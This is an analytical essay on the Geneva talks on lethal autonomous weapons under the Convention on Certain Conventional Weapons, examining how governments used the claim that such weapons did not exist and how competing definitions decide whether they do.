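# The charge of speculation in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

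## The Geneva talks and the main terms

Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, which find and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Some of these governments objected that campaigners for a ban wanted to regulate an imaginary weapon. Some people in and around the campaign now make a similar objection to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, which they call speculative.

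### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states adopted in October 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately. It now has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

The main text of the CCW contains hardly any rules about particular weapons. It covers how states join and how they can add to the treaty, while the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. A state can join the convention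 without accepting all five. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, while the protocol on leftover munitions had 97. Any party may propose a further protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover, which made the CCW an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons.

A proposed protocol can go further only if the parties agree to it by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe consensus as the absence of a formal objection. This is less demanding than unanimity, since a state can dislike much of a text and still let it through. But a single objection blocks the decision, so critics call consensus a de facto veto. Ebo and Prizeman, both officials of the UN disarmament office, add that in the Conference on Disarmament, which also decides by consensus, several states can "hide behind" the one that objects,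 so the opposition looks smaller than it is.

When consensus fails, the existing arrangement stays in place. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's meeting of CCW parties describes a minor case in which the chair proposed a revised agenda, there was no consensus on it, and the meeting went ahead with the version from two months earlier. The default matters more for a new weapon, because it leaves the weapon without any rule specific to it.

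That leaves supporters and opponents of a new protocol with very unequal jobs. Supporters have to bring every party to the point of at least tolerating it. An opponent need only say that the time has not come, and nobody rules on whether the reason is any good. "Premature" is also a comfortable thing for a government to say, because it can go on saying it for years without declaring itself against rules in principle. (Whether particular governments meant it tactically is a separate matter. By 2016 NGOs had decided that some did, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant in the talks who was sceptical of a ban. The rule works the same way for a sincere objection as for a tactical one.)

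There is still a serious case for the consensus rule. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with bringing a wide range of states into the CCW, including militarily significant ones, and a weapons treaty achieves less without the states likely to build the weapon. Supporters of a treaty can also go around the rule. When the CCW failed to deliver on landmines, and later on cluster munitions, like-minded states negotiated treaties elsewhere. In March 2013, North Korea, Iran and Syria objected to the final text of the Arms Trade Treaty, and the president of the conference ruled that there was no consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks on autonomous weapons, saw a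 risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty here too. A claim of prematurity can therefore be enough to stop negotiations in the CCW without preventing states from negotiating elsewhere.

### The talks from 2014 to 2026

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council in Geneva, and twenty states responded. Less than six months later, on 15 November, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on the topic. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), the campaign's own account of that meeting, notes that a single objection would have blocked the decision, but nobody objected. When delegations met the following May, most described autonomous weapons as not yet developed but still worth discussing. Hardly anyone at the outset treated the weapons'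 non-existence as a reason not to talk, but there was disagreement over whether it was a reason not to write rules.

| Date | Meeting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | First informal meeting of experts, 87 states | Opened the discussion, with France in the chair |
| April 2015 | Second informal meeting, 90 states | Continued it, with Germany in the chair |
| April 2016 | Third informal meeting, 95 states | Recommended a formal group |
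| December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) |
| November 2017 | First session of the GGE | Began the formal talks |
| 2018 and 2019 | GGE sessions | Adopted eleven guiding principles |
| November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | Gave the GGE two more years |

The informal meetings could not make binding decisions. Their chairs reported to the CCW parties, who then decided whether to continue the talks. The GGE, which any CCW party may attend, has a firmer status, but it cannot bind the parties either. Its 2018 mandate required it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. The report then went to a meeting of the parties, who also decide by consensus, so a party could block a proposal either in the group or at that meeting.

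The parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and it is the natural time for a larger decision. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia held up the conference on 16 November 2026 in a procedural dispute over the rights of observers. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

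### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The main civil society voice in these talks is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seven NGOs founded in New York on 19 October 2012. The campaign lists its founders as Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Article 36, a small British organisation that works on harm from weapons, says it was the first NGO to call for a ban (*Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London*). Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, Mary Wareham, and in November 2012 published *Losing Humanity*, the first long NGO report on autonomous weapons. By the campaign's public launch in London on 23 April 2013, its steering committee had grown to nine organisations.

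Many of the people involved had campaigned against other weapons. Jody Williams, one of the speakers at the launch, had received the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, and Wareham had worked on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. They knew the CCW and knew that a campaign could leave it to seek a treaty elsewhere.

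*Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) set out the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' original demand for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using such weapons. A ban is pre-emptive if states adopt it before anyone fields the weapon or uses it widely. In calling for one, the campaign conceded that the weapons lay in the future, a point opponents would later press. Williams also implied this at the launch, when she said that such a method of warfare should never be allowed "to come into existence". The campaign pointed out that several high-tech militaries were moving towards giving machines full combat autonomy. The rest of its case consisted of forecasts. It predicted that robots would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack was proportionate, and that nobody would clearly answer for what they did.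 It also predicted that states would race to acquire them, and that governments with fewer soldiers at risk might go to war more readily.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) still described its purpose as a pre-emptive ban when it addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2015. Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 300 member organisations, calls in *About Us* for a new treaty to "prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems". Regulation implies that some of these systems will remain lawful under conditions, and the proposal now covers autonomous weapons systems in general rather than only *fully* autonomous weapons. Such a treaty can apply to equipment already in service.

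### Four terms

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This follows the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, which *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) quotes in full. The Red Cross looks at two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it, so a drone that steers itself but waits for a person to choose the target does not qualify. The CCW calls its subject *lethal autonomous weapons systems* (LAWS). States disagree about how broadly to define LAWS, and therefore about whether any exist. The campaign's early term was *fully autonomous weapon*, meaning a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control.

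*Meaningful human control* is the campaign's standard for how far a person must understand a use of force, exercise judgement over it and be able to limit it. An officer might, for example, approve each strike a computer proposes but have only four seconds to look at it. The phrase lets people ask whether such an officer contributes anything to the decision. Wareham called the idea the main point of common ground at the 2014 meeting. The phrase is vague, and France found it contradictory because, in its view, a weapon under meaningful control would not be autonomous. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is little more exact. The text before the GGE in 2026 combined the two phrases, proposing "context appropriate human judgment and control".

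*Humanitarian disarmament* is the approach to arms control that starts from what weapons do to people, whereas older arms control tended to start from the balance of power between states. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, on the website that published Fruet (2026), gives the approach's purpose as preventing and remedying "arms-inflicted human suffering and environmental harm", and lists killer robots alongside landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Killer robots were an awkward addition to that list in 2012 because campaigners against fully autonomous weapons had to argue from harm they expected, while campaigners against landmines could bring survivors to a conference.

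*Existential risk from AI* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or some equally permanent catastrophe. A war that killed millions would be horrific, but it would not be existential in this sense if societies later recovered. The difficulty with evidence is greatest for existential risk, because nobody could document an extinction and then campaign for a treaty.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

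People who call a danger speculative can mean different things, and a reply to one meaning may not address the others.

People who call the talks speculative may mean that the weapon does not exist. Brazil made this point in Geneva in 2016, when it reminded delegates that the weapon they were trying to define was not yet there. This is a claim about the world's arsenals, and it could be correct in 2014 but false by 2026. Anyone can check it in principle, provided that people have first agreed what they are looking for. The PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a Russian account of the talks, uses the word in a closely related way when it says that the discussions will remain "in a very speculative form" until states clarify their subject.

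They may mean instead that the effects are unknown. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* describes how this problem obstructed the legal debate. Some delegations held that the weapons could never comply with the laws of war, others that they might comply better than soldiers do, and neither side could prove its claim. France concluded that a preventive prohibition would be premature. But whether a weapon exists is a separate question from whether its effects are known. An army can field a system whose behaviour in a crowded city nobody can predict. CCW parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them, and did not have to guess at the main effect because the protocol covers lasers *designed* to cause permanent blindness.

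When a weapon's effects are unknown, nobody can show whether it will break the law or comply with it, so the argument that states should therefore wait needs a further premise about which mistake is worse. France saw the danger in prohibiting something that might turn out to be lawful and even useful. In den Bosch worried instead that technology would overtake the talks while states waited.

Or they may mean that the fear comes from fiction, which is a claim about where people got the belief. The campaign anticipated this charge at its 2013 launch, where the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that killer robots were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons. Even if every campaigner had taken the idea from a film, the weapon might still exist and kill the wrong people. The source of the fear matters in a more limited way, because someone who pictures a machine with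 a will of its own may look for the wrong danger and miss a crude sensor that cannot tell a farmer from a fighter.

In practice, speakers seldom separate the three. Evans reports that at the GGE's first session in 2017, the United States and the United Kingdom said it was "too early" to support a prohibition, while states disagreed about whether such weapons existed at all. "Too early" could mean either that the weapons did not exist yet or that their effects were unknown. A government that drops the first objection can switch to the second, which blocks a negotiation just as well under the consensus rule.

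The charge of speculation is equally ambiguous when critics make it against warnings of human extinction from AI. They may mean that no AI system with the power to end humanity exists, that nobody can know what such a system would do, or that the worry comes from films. Each claim needs its own evidence. A campaigner who makes the charge may have heard the same version of it from a government in Geneva.

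## The argument that the weapons did not exist

Between 2014 and 2019, governments in Geneva repeatedly said that the weapon under discussion did not exist. Some were only describing the state of the technology. Others gave this as a reason not to write rules, and Russia came close to giving it as a reason not to hold the talks.

### What governments said from 2014 to 2019

The claim came up most at the third informal meeting, in April 2016. Wareham, in the campaign's report on that week, noted "general agreement" that the weapons did not exist yet and named sixteen states that affirmed it: Ecuador, Egypt, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Poland, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ecuador, Egypt and Mexico affirmed it even though they wanted a ban. The German chair called the weapons' nonexistence a "common understanding"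 in his first draft of the recommendations, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, though Pakistan and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) disputed it.

Five states went further and, according to Acheson in *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 2*, saw the weapons as a distant possibility that might never exist: Israel, Japan, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016) confirms that all five spoke on 11 April, the opening day. Acheson favoured a ban and summarised the five speeches in one sentence, so it is hard to tell which governments called the weapons distant and which said they might never exist. Wareham's notes on the same debate record Spain as denying that it had such weapons or "any intention to have them in the future". Turkey hesitated over a ban because the weapons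 were "hypothetical".

The British position is easier to follow because ministers and officials put it in letters. On 1 May 2015 the Foreign Secretary replied to British members of the campaign that a fully autonomous weapon able to meet all the requirements of British targeting would need programming "beyond even that envisaged for the future" (quoted in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons*, 2016). His claim applied only to a weapon good enough for the British targeting process. A less scrupulous government could build a worse one much sooner, which was what the campaign feared. By 2017 the qualification had gone. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the British view that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist".

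A weapon might never exist because engineers cannot build it, or because no army wants it. The Foreign Secretary gave the engineering reason. France gave the military one in 2016, arguing that commanders need to know what is happening and keep control, so they would have no use for a weapon with no link to a human operator. This is a plausible account of what commanders want, but an odd reason to oppose a ban, because a state gives up nothing by renouncing a useless weapon. France could, however, lose the freedom to build other weapons if a ban were loosely worded. That concern is about drafting, and it would be just as reasonable if the useless weapon already existed.

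Russia made the argument in writing twice. On 10 November 2017, days before the GGE first met, it submitted a paper that named "the lack of working samples" as the main problem in the discussion, as quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*. In the next sentence, which appears in Thubron's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, Russia granted that there were precedents but said they hardly justified preventive measures against a much wider and more complex class of weapons, of which humanity had only a "rather approximate" understanding. That year it also rejected what it called "alarmist assessments" that fully autonomous weapons would inevitably appear in the coming years.

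In the second paper, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (4 April 2018), the Russian Federation complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", the phrase that people quote most. Russia said the discussions were speculative because no LAWS were in operation and states had no general understanding of what the term covered. In the same paragraph, it acknowledged that some governments counted semi-autonomous and automated systems as LAWS and believed that such weapons were already in wide use. So Russia knew that its claim that no LAWS were in operation depended on the unsettled meaning of the term.

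Russian delegates still made this argument in 2019. They spoke of "potential LAWS" and objected that nobody could give valid examples of the harm such weapons did, since nobody had shown that the weapons existed.

### The premises

No government set the argument out step by step, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. Lethal autonomous weapons do not exist.
2. Nobody can define or assess a weapon that does not exist.
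3. States should not restrict a weapon that nobody can define or assess.
4. So states should not adopt new rules on lethal autonomous weapons.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of them. In 2016, hardly anyone rejected the first premise.

Brazil gave the best explanation of why it mattered that the weapons did not exist. States negotiating on other weapons had usually settled definitions late, and campaigners took this to mean that they could do so again. Brazil argued that those weapons had existed for decades, so negotiators could leave the wording vague and still know what they were discussing, as they could with landmines. They had no such shared experience of LAWS. Other governments made a similar point about judging whether LAWS would comply with the laws of war. Greece said that doing so would "amount to an oracle of Delphi",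 and Finland thought it impossible because nobody knew how the technology would develop.

Governments kept doing what is impossible according to the second premise. France defined LAWS in some detail in 2016, including their ability to move and adapt to their surroundings. The Netherlands defined fully autonomous weapons and said that they did not exist and were unlikely to within the next few decades, but still firmly rejected them. Germany held that, given the state of AI, a legal review would inevitably find LAWS illegal.

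Britain judged the legality of autonomous weapons even though its government thought they might never exist. In May 2016 Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, told the campaign that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Yet in a letter of 8 December 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence (2017) defined LAWS and assessed them. An official wrote that, whatever their characteristics, such weapons could not satisfy the rules on proportionality and on telling civilians from combatants, so it was "highly likely they would be de facto illegal".

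Ellwood probably meant something narrower. His letter complained that states disagreed over whether a prohibition would include existing highly automated systems, and a government can describe a weapon to its own satisfaction without other governments accepting the description. On this reading his point is fair, because a treaty needs an agreed scope. But then the obstacle was a disagreement over weapons that already existed, and it had little to do with the fact that others did not.

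The third premise concerns what to do under uncertainty. Ellwood defended it by saying that seeking a ban without understanding both the opportunities and the dangers would risk unhelpfully general wording. Sierra Leone started from the same uncertainty in 2016 and said that states should not deploy LAWS unless they were "absolutely sure" that the weapons would operate reliably and within the law. Switzerland had similarly said in 2015 that a state should not field a system if it cannot reliably assess whether the system acts predictably and lawfully.

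Switzerland was cautious about deployment but also sceptical of a general preventive ban. These positions are consistent, because a state that declines to field an untested weapon can reverse its decision when the tests improve, whereas a treaty is hard to undo. But this kind of caution only works if other states are equally scrupulous, and nothing obliges them to be. Austria addressed this problem in 2016 by asking states to suspend, during the talks, any activities that might prejudge the outcome. The third premise needs some answer of this kind, since the better information a state is waiting for may come from someone else's use of the weapon.

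Egypt challenged the whole argument in April 2016. If everyone agreed that LAWS did not exist, its delegate asked, "what's the difficulty" in banning them before they did? Egypt also saw a contradiction in states having national policies on weapons they did not have. The obvious target was the United States, whose Defense Department had issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The Americans said the directive neither encouraged nor prohibited LAWS and only set out what the acquisition process required. This partly answers Egypt, because a procedure for examining a future weapon requires less knowledge of it than a prohibition does. But officials who can tell their own engineers which weapons need special examination can already define those weapons to some extent.

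Governments also drew conclusions of different strength, and Russia's was the strongest. At the end of the April 2016 meeting, it said that even moving to more formal discussion was "premature", citing "divergent and conflicting positions" about what the subject was. That August, some thirty states backed the creation of the GGE, and only Russia indicated that it might block the group, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moscow contemplates robot arms control*. In the end it did not. France, Italy and Switzerland were content to talk but thought a ban premature. Britain supported the talks but saw no need for any treaty. Most of the governments that accepted the first premise wanted the talks to continue, so they can't have thought that the weapon's absence left nothing to discuss.

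### Definitions, useful technology and existing law

Speakers usually combined the non-existence argument with one or more of three others: that states must agree on a definition first, that a ban would hold back civilian AI or more precise weapons, and that existing law is enough. Human Rights Watch (2016) tried to separate some of these arguments in a speech to the April meeting, listing five "fallacies" of the talks.

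If someone had shown delegates in Geneva an undisputed lethal autonomous weapon in 2016, it would have refuted the argument that the weapons did not exist without answering the other arguments behind the charge of speculation.

The demand for a definition would have been easier to meet, but states would still have had to decide which other weapons belonged in the same category as the weapon outside. Human Rights Watch's speaker, who had taken part in seven weapons negotiations over 22 years, said that definitions were "almost always the last thing agreed to", because they determine how strong a treaty is. The speaker also pointed out that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the United States had already supplied working definitions. These points answer a government that refuses to start negotiating without a finished definition, but they do less to address Brazil's worry that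 negotiators lacked a shared understanding of the weapons.

The argument that a ban would hold back useful technology would have passed the test almost unchanged. Russia wrote in 2017 that nobody could clearly separate civilian from military development of autonomous systems, and that work on LAWS should not restrict the benefits of such technology. Italy feared for "very useful civilian applications". The Netherlands thought a moratorium unworkable because most of the AI came from civilian work such as self-driving cars. These are predictions about how a ban would affect research, and a ban on *using* a weapon need not have much effect on research into cars. The Dutch objection has more force against a moratorium on development, which was part of what the campaign wanted.

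The claim about precision is different because it credits the weapons themselves with benefits, so anyone who makes it has to know something about how they would perform. A government cannot easily say both that nobody can assess LAWS and that LAWS would spare civilians. It can say that they *might*, as France did, and that the possibility is worth keeping open.

The claim that existing law is enough is the hardest to reconcile with the second premise. Britain maintained that the law was sufficient to assess whether any future weapon, including LAWS, could be used legally. If so, lawyers can assess a weapon that does not yet exist, and the non-existence argument fails at its second premise. Human Rights Watch replied that governments had said the same about landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and that states had later found additional law useful. It also called for new law specifically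 because a ban stigmatises a weapon, which a legal review inside a defence ministry cannot do.

The table shows how seven European governments combined these positions, mostly as recorded up to 2017 by Kayser and Denk and by Wareham. The entries for Russia come largely from its own papers.

| State | Are the weapons here? | Definition | Useful technology | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | Needed before the talks could advance | A ban could restrict civilian AI | Enough |
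| United Kingdom | No, and perhaps never | Needed before substantive progress | A ban could stifle research, for example on logistics | Enough |
| France | No | Useful, but not a precondition | Autonomous systems might obey the law better than people | Enough for now |
| Spain | No | Needed before any moratorium | A ban could affect civil uses | Wanted appropriate regulation |
| Netherlands | Only the less advanced kind | Offered its own | A moratorium could slow civilian AI | Enough |
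| Italy | Described a field in constant evolution | Offered its own | A ban would hinder civilian uses | Enough |
| Switzerland | No | Wanted a working definition suited to the stage of the debate | Not a main argument | The starting point, with further rules possible |

Spain and the United Kingdom look alike in the first three columns, and both called a ban premature, but only Spain's objection would have ended once states agreed on a definition. Spain had said in 2014 that a moratorium was premature until states defined its scope, and in 2017 it wanted them to agree on a definition and then "regulate the matter appropriately". The British government would still have said that existing law was enough.

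The Netherlands opposed new rules without denying that the weapons existed. It said that some autonomous weapons, such as the Goalkeeper and Patriot defence systems, were already in service and that they raised no legal or moral question.

The United States gave a clearer example in November 2017, when it told the GGE that it was "premature" even to develop a definition, and that autonomy could improve the guidance of missiles and bombs and so reduce accidental strikes on civilians, according to Common Dreams' *'These Will Be Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, which drew on the Associated Press. American delegates had earlier treated the weapons as something yet to come. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), for example, refers to "possible future development and use", and Wareham included the Americans on her list in 2016.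 But their 2017 argument did not depend on the weapons not existing, and they could have repeated it after the first such weapon entered service. Its weakness was that the United States already had a working definition for its own purposes and knew enough about autonomous weapons to advertise their advantages, so it was calling premature only a definition that would bind it along with everybody else.

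### The campaign's version of the first premise

By calling for a pre-emptive ban, campaigners had conceded that the weapons did not yet exist, and they continued to say so. Human Rights Watch told delegates in 2016 that they were discussing "future weapons systems". UNA-UK, the British United Nations association and a member of the campaign, wrote before one round of talks that "these weapons do not yet exist". In March 2019, Docherty (2019), speaking for Human Rights Watch in *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, still described the dangers of "the prospect" of weapons that could select their own targets. Governments that wanted a ban agreed. Mexico called its proposal preventive "since the weapons still do not exist", and Costa Rica wanted a prohibition "before they are built".

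Campaigners disputed how far off the weapons were. Noel Sharkey, speaking for ICRAC on 14 April 2016, called the claim of non-existence "partially true" and said that it hid how openly a number of states were rushing to develop the weapons. *ICRAC statement on security to the 2016 UN CCW Expert Meeting* (Sauer, 2016) contains the speech, which mentions tanks, fighter planes, ships and submarines. Acheson similarly pointed to weapons already in use, such as Israel's Harpy drone, which detected and destroyed radar emitters automatically, and argued that the next step could hardly be so far away.

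Campaigners accepted that the weapons did not exist yet. They argued, roughly, that states should ban them immediately because several were building towards them and a ban would be much harder to get once armies had them. Russia, by contrast, saw the weapons' absence as a reason to wait. In November 2017 the campaign asked for a finished protocol by the end of 2019.

This argument depends on the claim that the opportunity for a ban would pass. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, though sceptical of a ban, gives that claim some support. It observed that none of the fourteen states then calling for a ban could build LAWS on its own, or would be able to in the foreseeable future, and it predicted that more states would oppose a ban as the technology spread and they became able to build the weapons. The essay treats this as a reason to give up on prohibition and write a code of conduct, but a campaigner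 could accept the same forecast and conclude that a ban was urgent.

The short-term forecast was too pessimistic about the number of states that would support a ban. By November 2017 the campaign's count had risen to 22, and the new supporters included Brazil, which had earlier worried about definitions. Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that a majority of states at that month's meeting saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. But the essay that made the forecast was concerned with the states capable of building the weapons, and those states were not changing their minds.

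Conceding that the weapons did not yet exist also left supporters of a ban open to demands for proof that no forecast can give. They could have said, as the Dutch government did, that autonomous weapons were already in service, but then they would have had to explain what was wrong with a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

### Whether governments meant it

Human Rights Watch said in 2016 that the recurring objections had the effect, "and possibly the intention", of slowing progress. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, by contrast, said that states' reluctance also expressed a sincere belief that it was too early to decide on weapons nobody had yet seen, and called this "just prudence".

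Russia pressed the argument hardest. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One in 2017 that the Russian position was "a bit incongruous". He said Russia was telling others not to discuss these weapons because they did not exist, while "it sure looks like Russian companies are racing to develop them". He cited numerous statements by Russian commanders about building such weapons. Others at the meeting noted that the arms maker Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons that it said could target and fire autonomously.

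Samuel Bendett, a Russia specialist at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, thought the Russian position was more nuanced than its strongest language suggested. He said Russians were themselves "unsure how exactly AI-driven military robotics systems would function", because the idea of using AI in battle was still evolving.

The two remarks are compatible. A company that is racing to develop a weapon does not have it yet, so Scharre's evidence does not refute the first premise. A sales brochure is also poor evidence that a product works. But his evidence weakens the suggestion that LAWS were too remote to be worth regulating, since companies and armies do not usually spend money on something they regard as idle speculation. Bendett's own research also weakens it. He described a 2014 defence ministry plan for military robotics up to 2025, an annual conference on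 robots in the armed forces from 2016, and at least ten research centres studying autonomy in warfare. Officials can pay for all that and still not know what they will get. Not knowing is a good reason to want no rules yet, and a government may hold that view sincerely while also finding it convenient.

An attendee who would not be named told Defense One that the Russians were simply "not interested in making progress". That may be true, but ordinary strategic interest does not quite explain their position. Russia trailed the United States and China in AI, so it had some reason to want limits on the technology, yet it opposed every limit proposed, including a voluntary code of conduct. Bendett suggested that Russia objects on principle to international bodies that constrain sovereign states, and the 2018 paper fits this well. In it Russia insisted that the forms of human control should stay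 "at the discretion of States", and that no definition should sort weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to the political preferences of one group of countries. These objections concern who writes the rules, and would apply equally to weapons that already existed.

If this was a large part of the motive, better evidence about the world's arsenals would not have changed Russia's position much. Its papers give some reason to think so. In 2017 it called the lack of working samples the main problem, which implies that a working sample would have helped. Five months later it asked the GGE to leave out existing military systems with a high degree of autonomy, including drones, which excluded in advance almost anything a critic could have produced as a sample.

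## How the definition decides whether the weapons exist

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the Review Conference of December 2016 said that lethal autonomous weapons systems still lacked a clear and agreed definition. Its next sentence was "Most states deny the existence of such systems". Without an agreed definition, each government was denying the existence of the weapon it had itself described, and the descriptions differed a great deal. Nobody had a weapon that met the narrowest description in 2016, and probably nobody has one now, but US Navy ships had for decades carried weapons that met the broadest.

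### Narrow definitions

British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a machine that could grasp higher-level intent, so that a commander could state the desired result and leave the machine to work out the rest. British delegates took this view to Geneva in November 2017. According to Acheson's notes, they described an autonomous system as one that understands "a high level of intent", takes appropriate action to bring about a desired state, and can follow a course of action without much human oversight or control, "though these may still be present".

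Under the British definition, a machine could be autonomous even if a person watched it the whole time, because the test was what the machine understood. The same test excluded some alarming weapons. A cheap drone that flew off and attacked whatever its camera matched to a stored image would not have counted as autonomous, because it understood too little.

France instead defined the weapons by the absence of human involvement. Its delegates described a mobile system that selects a target and fires lethal munitions at it without any human intervention or validation. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, the system also had to have "absolutely no link" of communication or control with the chain of command, and its capacity to teach itself would make its behaviour somewhat unpredictable. France excluded weapons that a person supervises or operates remotely, as well as those it considered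 merely automatic. Under this definition, an army could exclude a weapon by keeping a radio channel open to it.

China gave the longest list of conditions, in a paper of April 2018. A lethal autonomous weapon had five characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
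4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

*China's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on an online forum, calls this definition "somewhat narrow", which understates how narrow it is. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, called it very narrow and noted that China circulated it only days before its delegation called for a ban. China could support that ban with little effect on its own forces, since a weapon with all five characteristics would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else.

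In April 2018, Russia asked that the definition of LAWS leave out existing highly automated systems. It argued that these systems already hit their targets selectively and complied with the laws of war, often working more effectively than a human controller could. It also objected to defining LAWS by target identification and the command to strike, because "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems". Russia thus accepted that weapons performing those two functions were already in service.

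The same paper quotes a working definition from the Russian defence ministry, which counts as an "autonomous weapons system" any unmanned equipment, other than a munition, that performs military tasks autonomously, under remote control, or by a mixture of the two. A remotely piloted drone would qualify. So the ministry had plenty of autonomous weapons systems, while Russian diplomats opposed discussing drones at all. (Russia could reply that the ministry's term lacks the word "lethal" and was never meant for a treaty.)

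In November 2017, France and Italy said the subject was future technology only, while Egypt thought it could include existing systems. By the following April, delegates were treating existence as part of the problem of definition. A United Nations summary of that session lists "whether LAWS currently exist or not" among the issues, beside lethality and a "stop button". If the definition covers only future weapons, the claim that none exist can never be false, because a weapon would drop out of the category as soon as an army fielded it. The claim would then be true by definition, and nobody could learn from it what weapons armies have.

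### Functional definitions

The Red Cross's two critical functions concern only what the weapon does. Selecting a target covers searching for, identifying and tracking it, and attacking covers damaging or destroying it. A weapon does not have to learn, adapt or understand anything to qualify. Norway described autonomous weapons in much the same way in 2017, as systems that "search for, identify, and engage targets using lethal force without human intervention".

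The United States uses a similar definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, issued that January, treats a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to fire. Such weapons are therefore autonomous under the American definition but not under the French one. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the American definitions are based mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than on how sophisticated the technology is.

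The directive calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself onto a tank the operator chose is semi-autonomous. The operator may also choose a particular formation of tanks. But a model of tank is too general to count as a specific group, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model would be autonomous.

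Even so, the boundary is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. The directive does not specify how tightly bound such a group must be.

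The functional approach needs exclusions of its own. Read literally, "select and engage" might cover a landmine, which goes off under whoever steps on it without anyone deciding at that moment. The American directive and the Russian ministry's definitions both exclude mines. This is reasonable, as mines have their own CCW protocol, but it shows that whoever writes a broad definition also chooses, partly for convenience, which existing weapons to discuss.

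### Later changes

China's position has changed the most. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the five characteristics to describe only "unacceptable" systems, which states could prohibit on the model of the protocol on blinding lasers. The paper adds a class of "acceptable" systems, which may be highly autonomous but always stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and can be suspended by people at any time. Each state would choose its own measures to regulate these.

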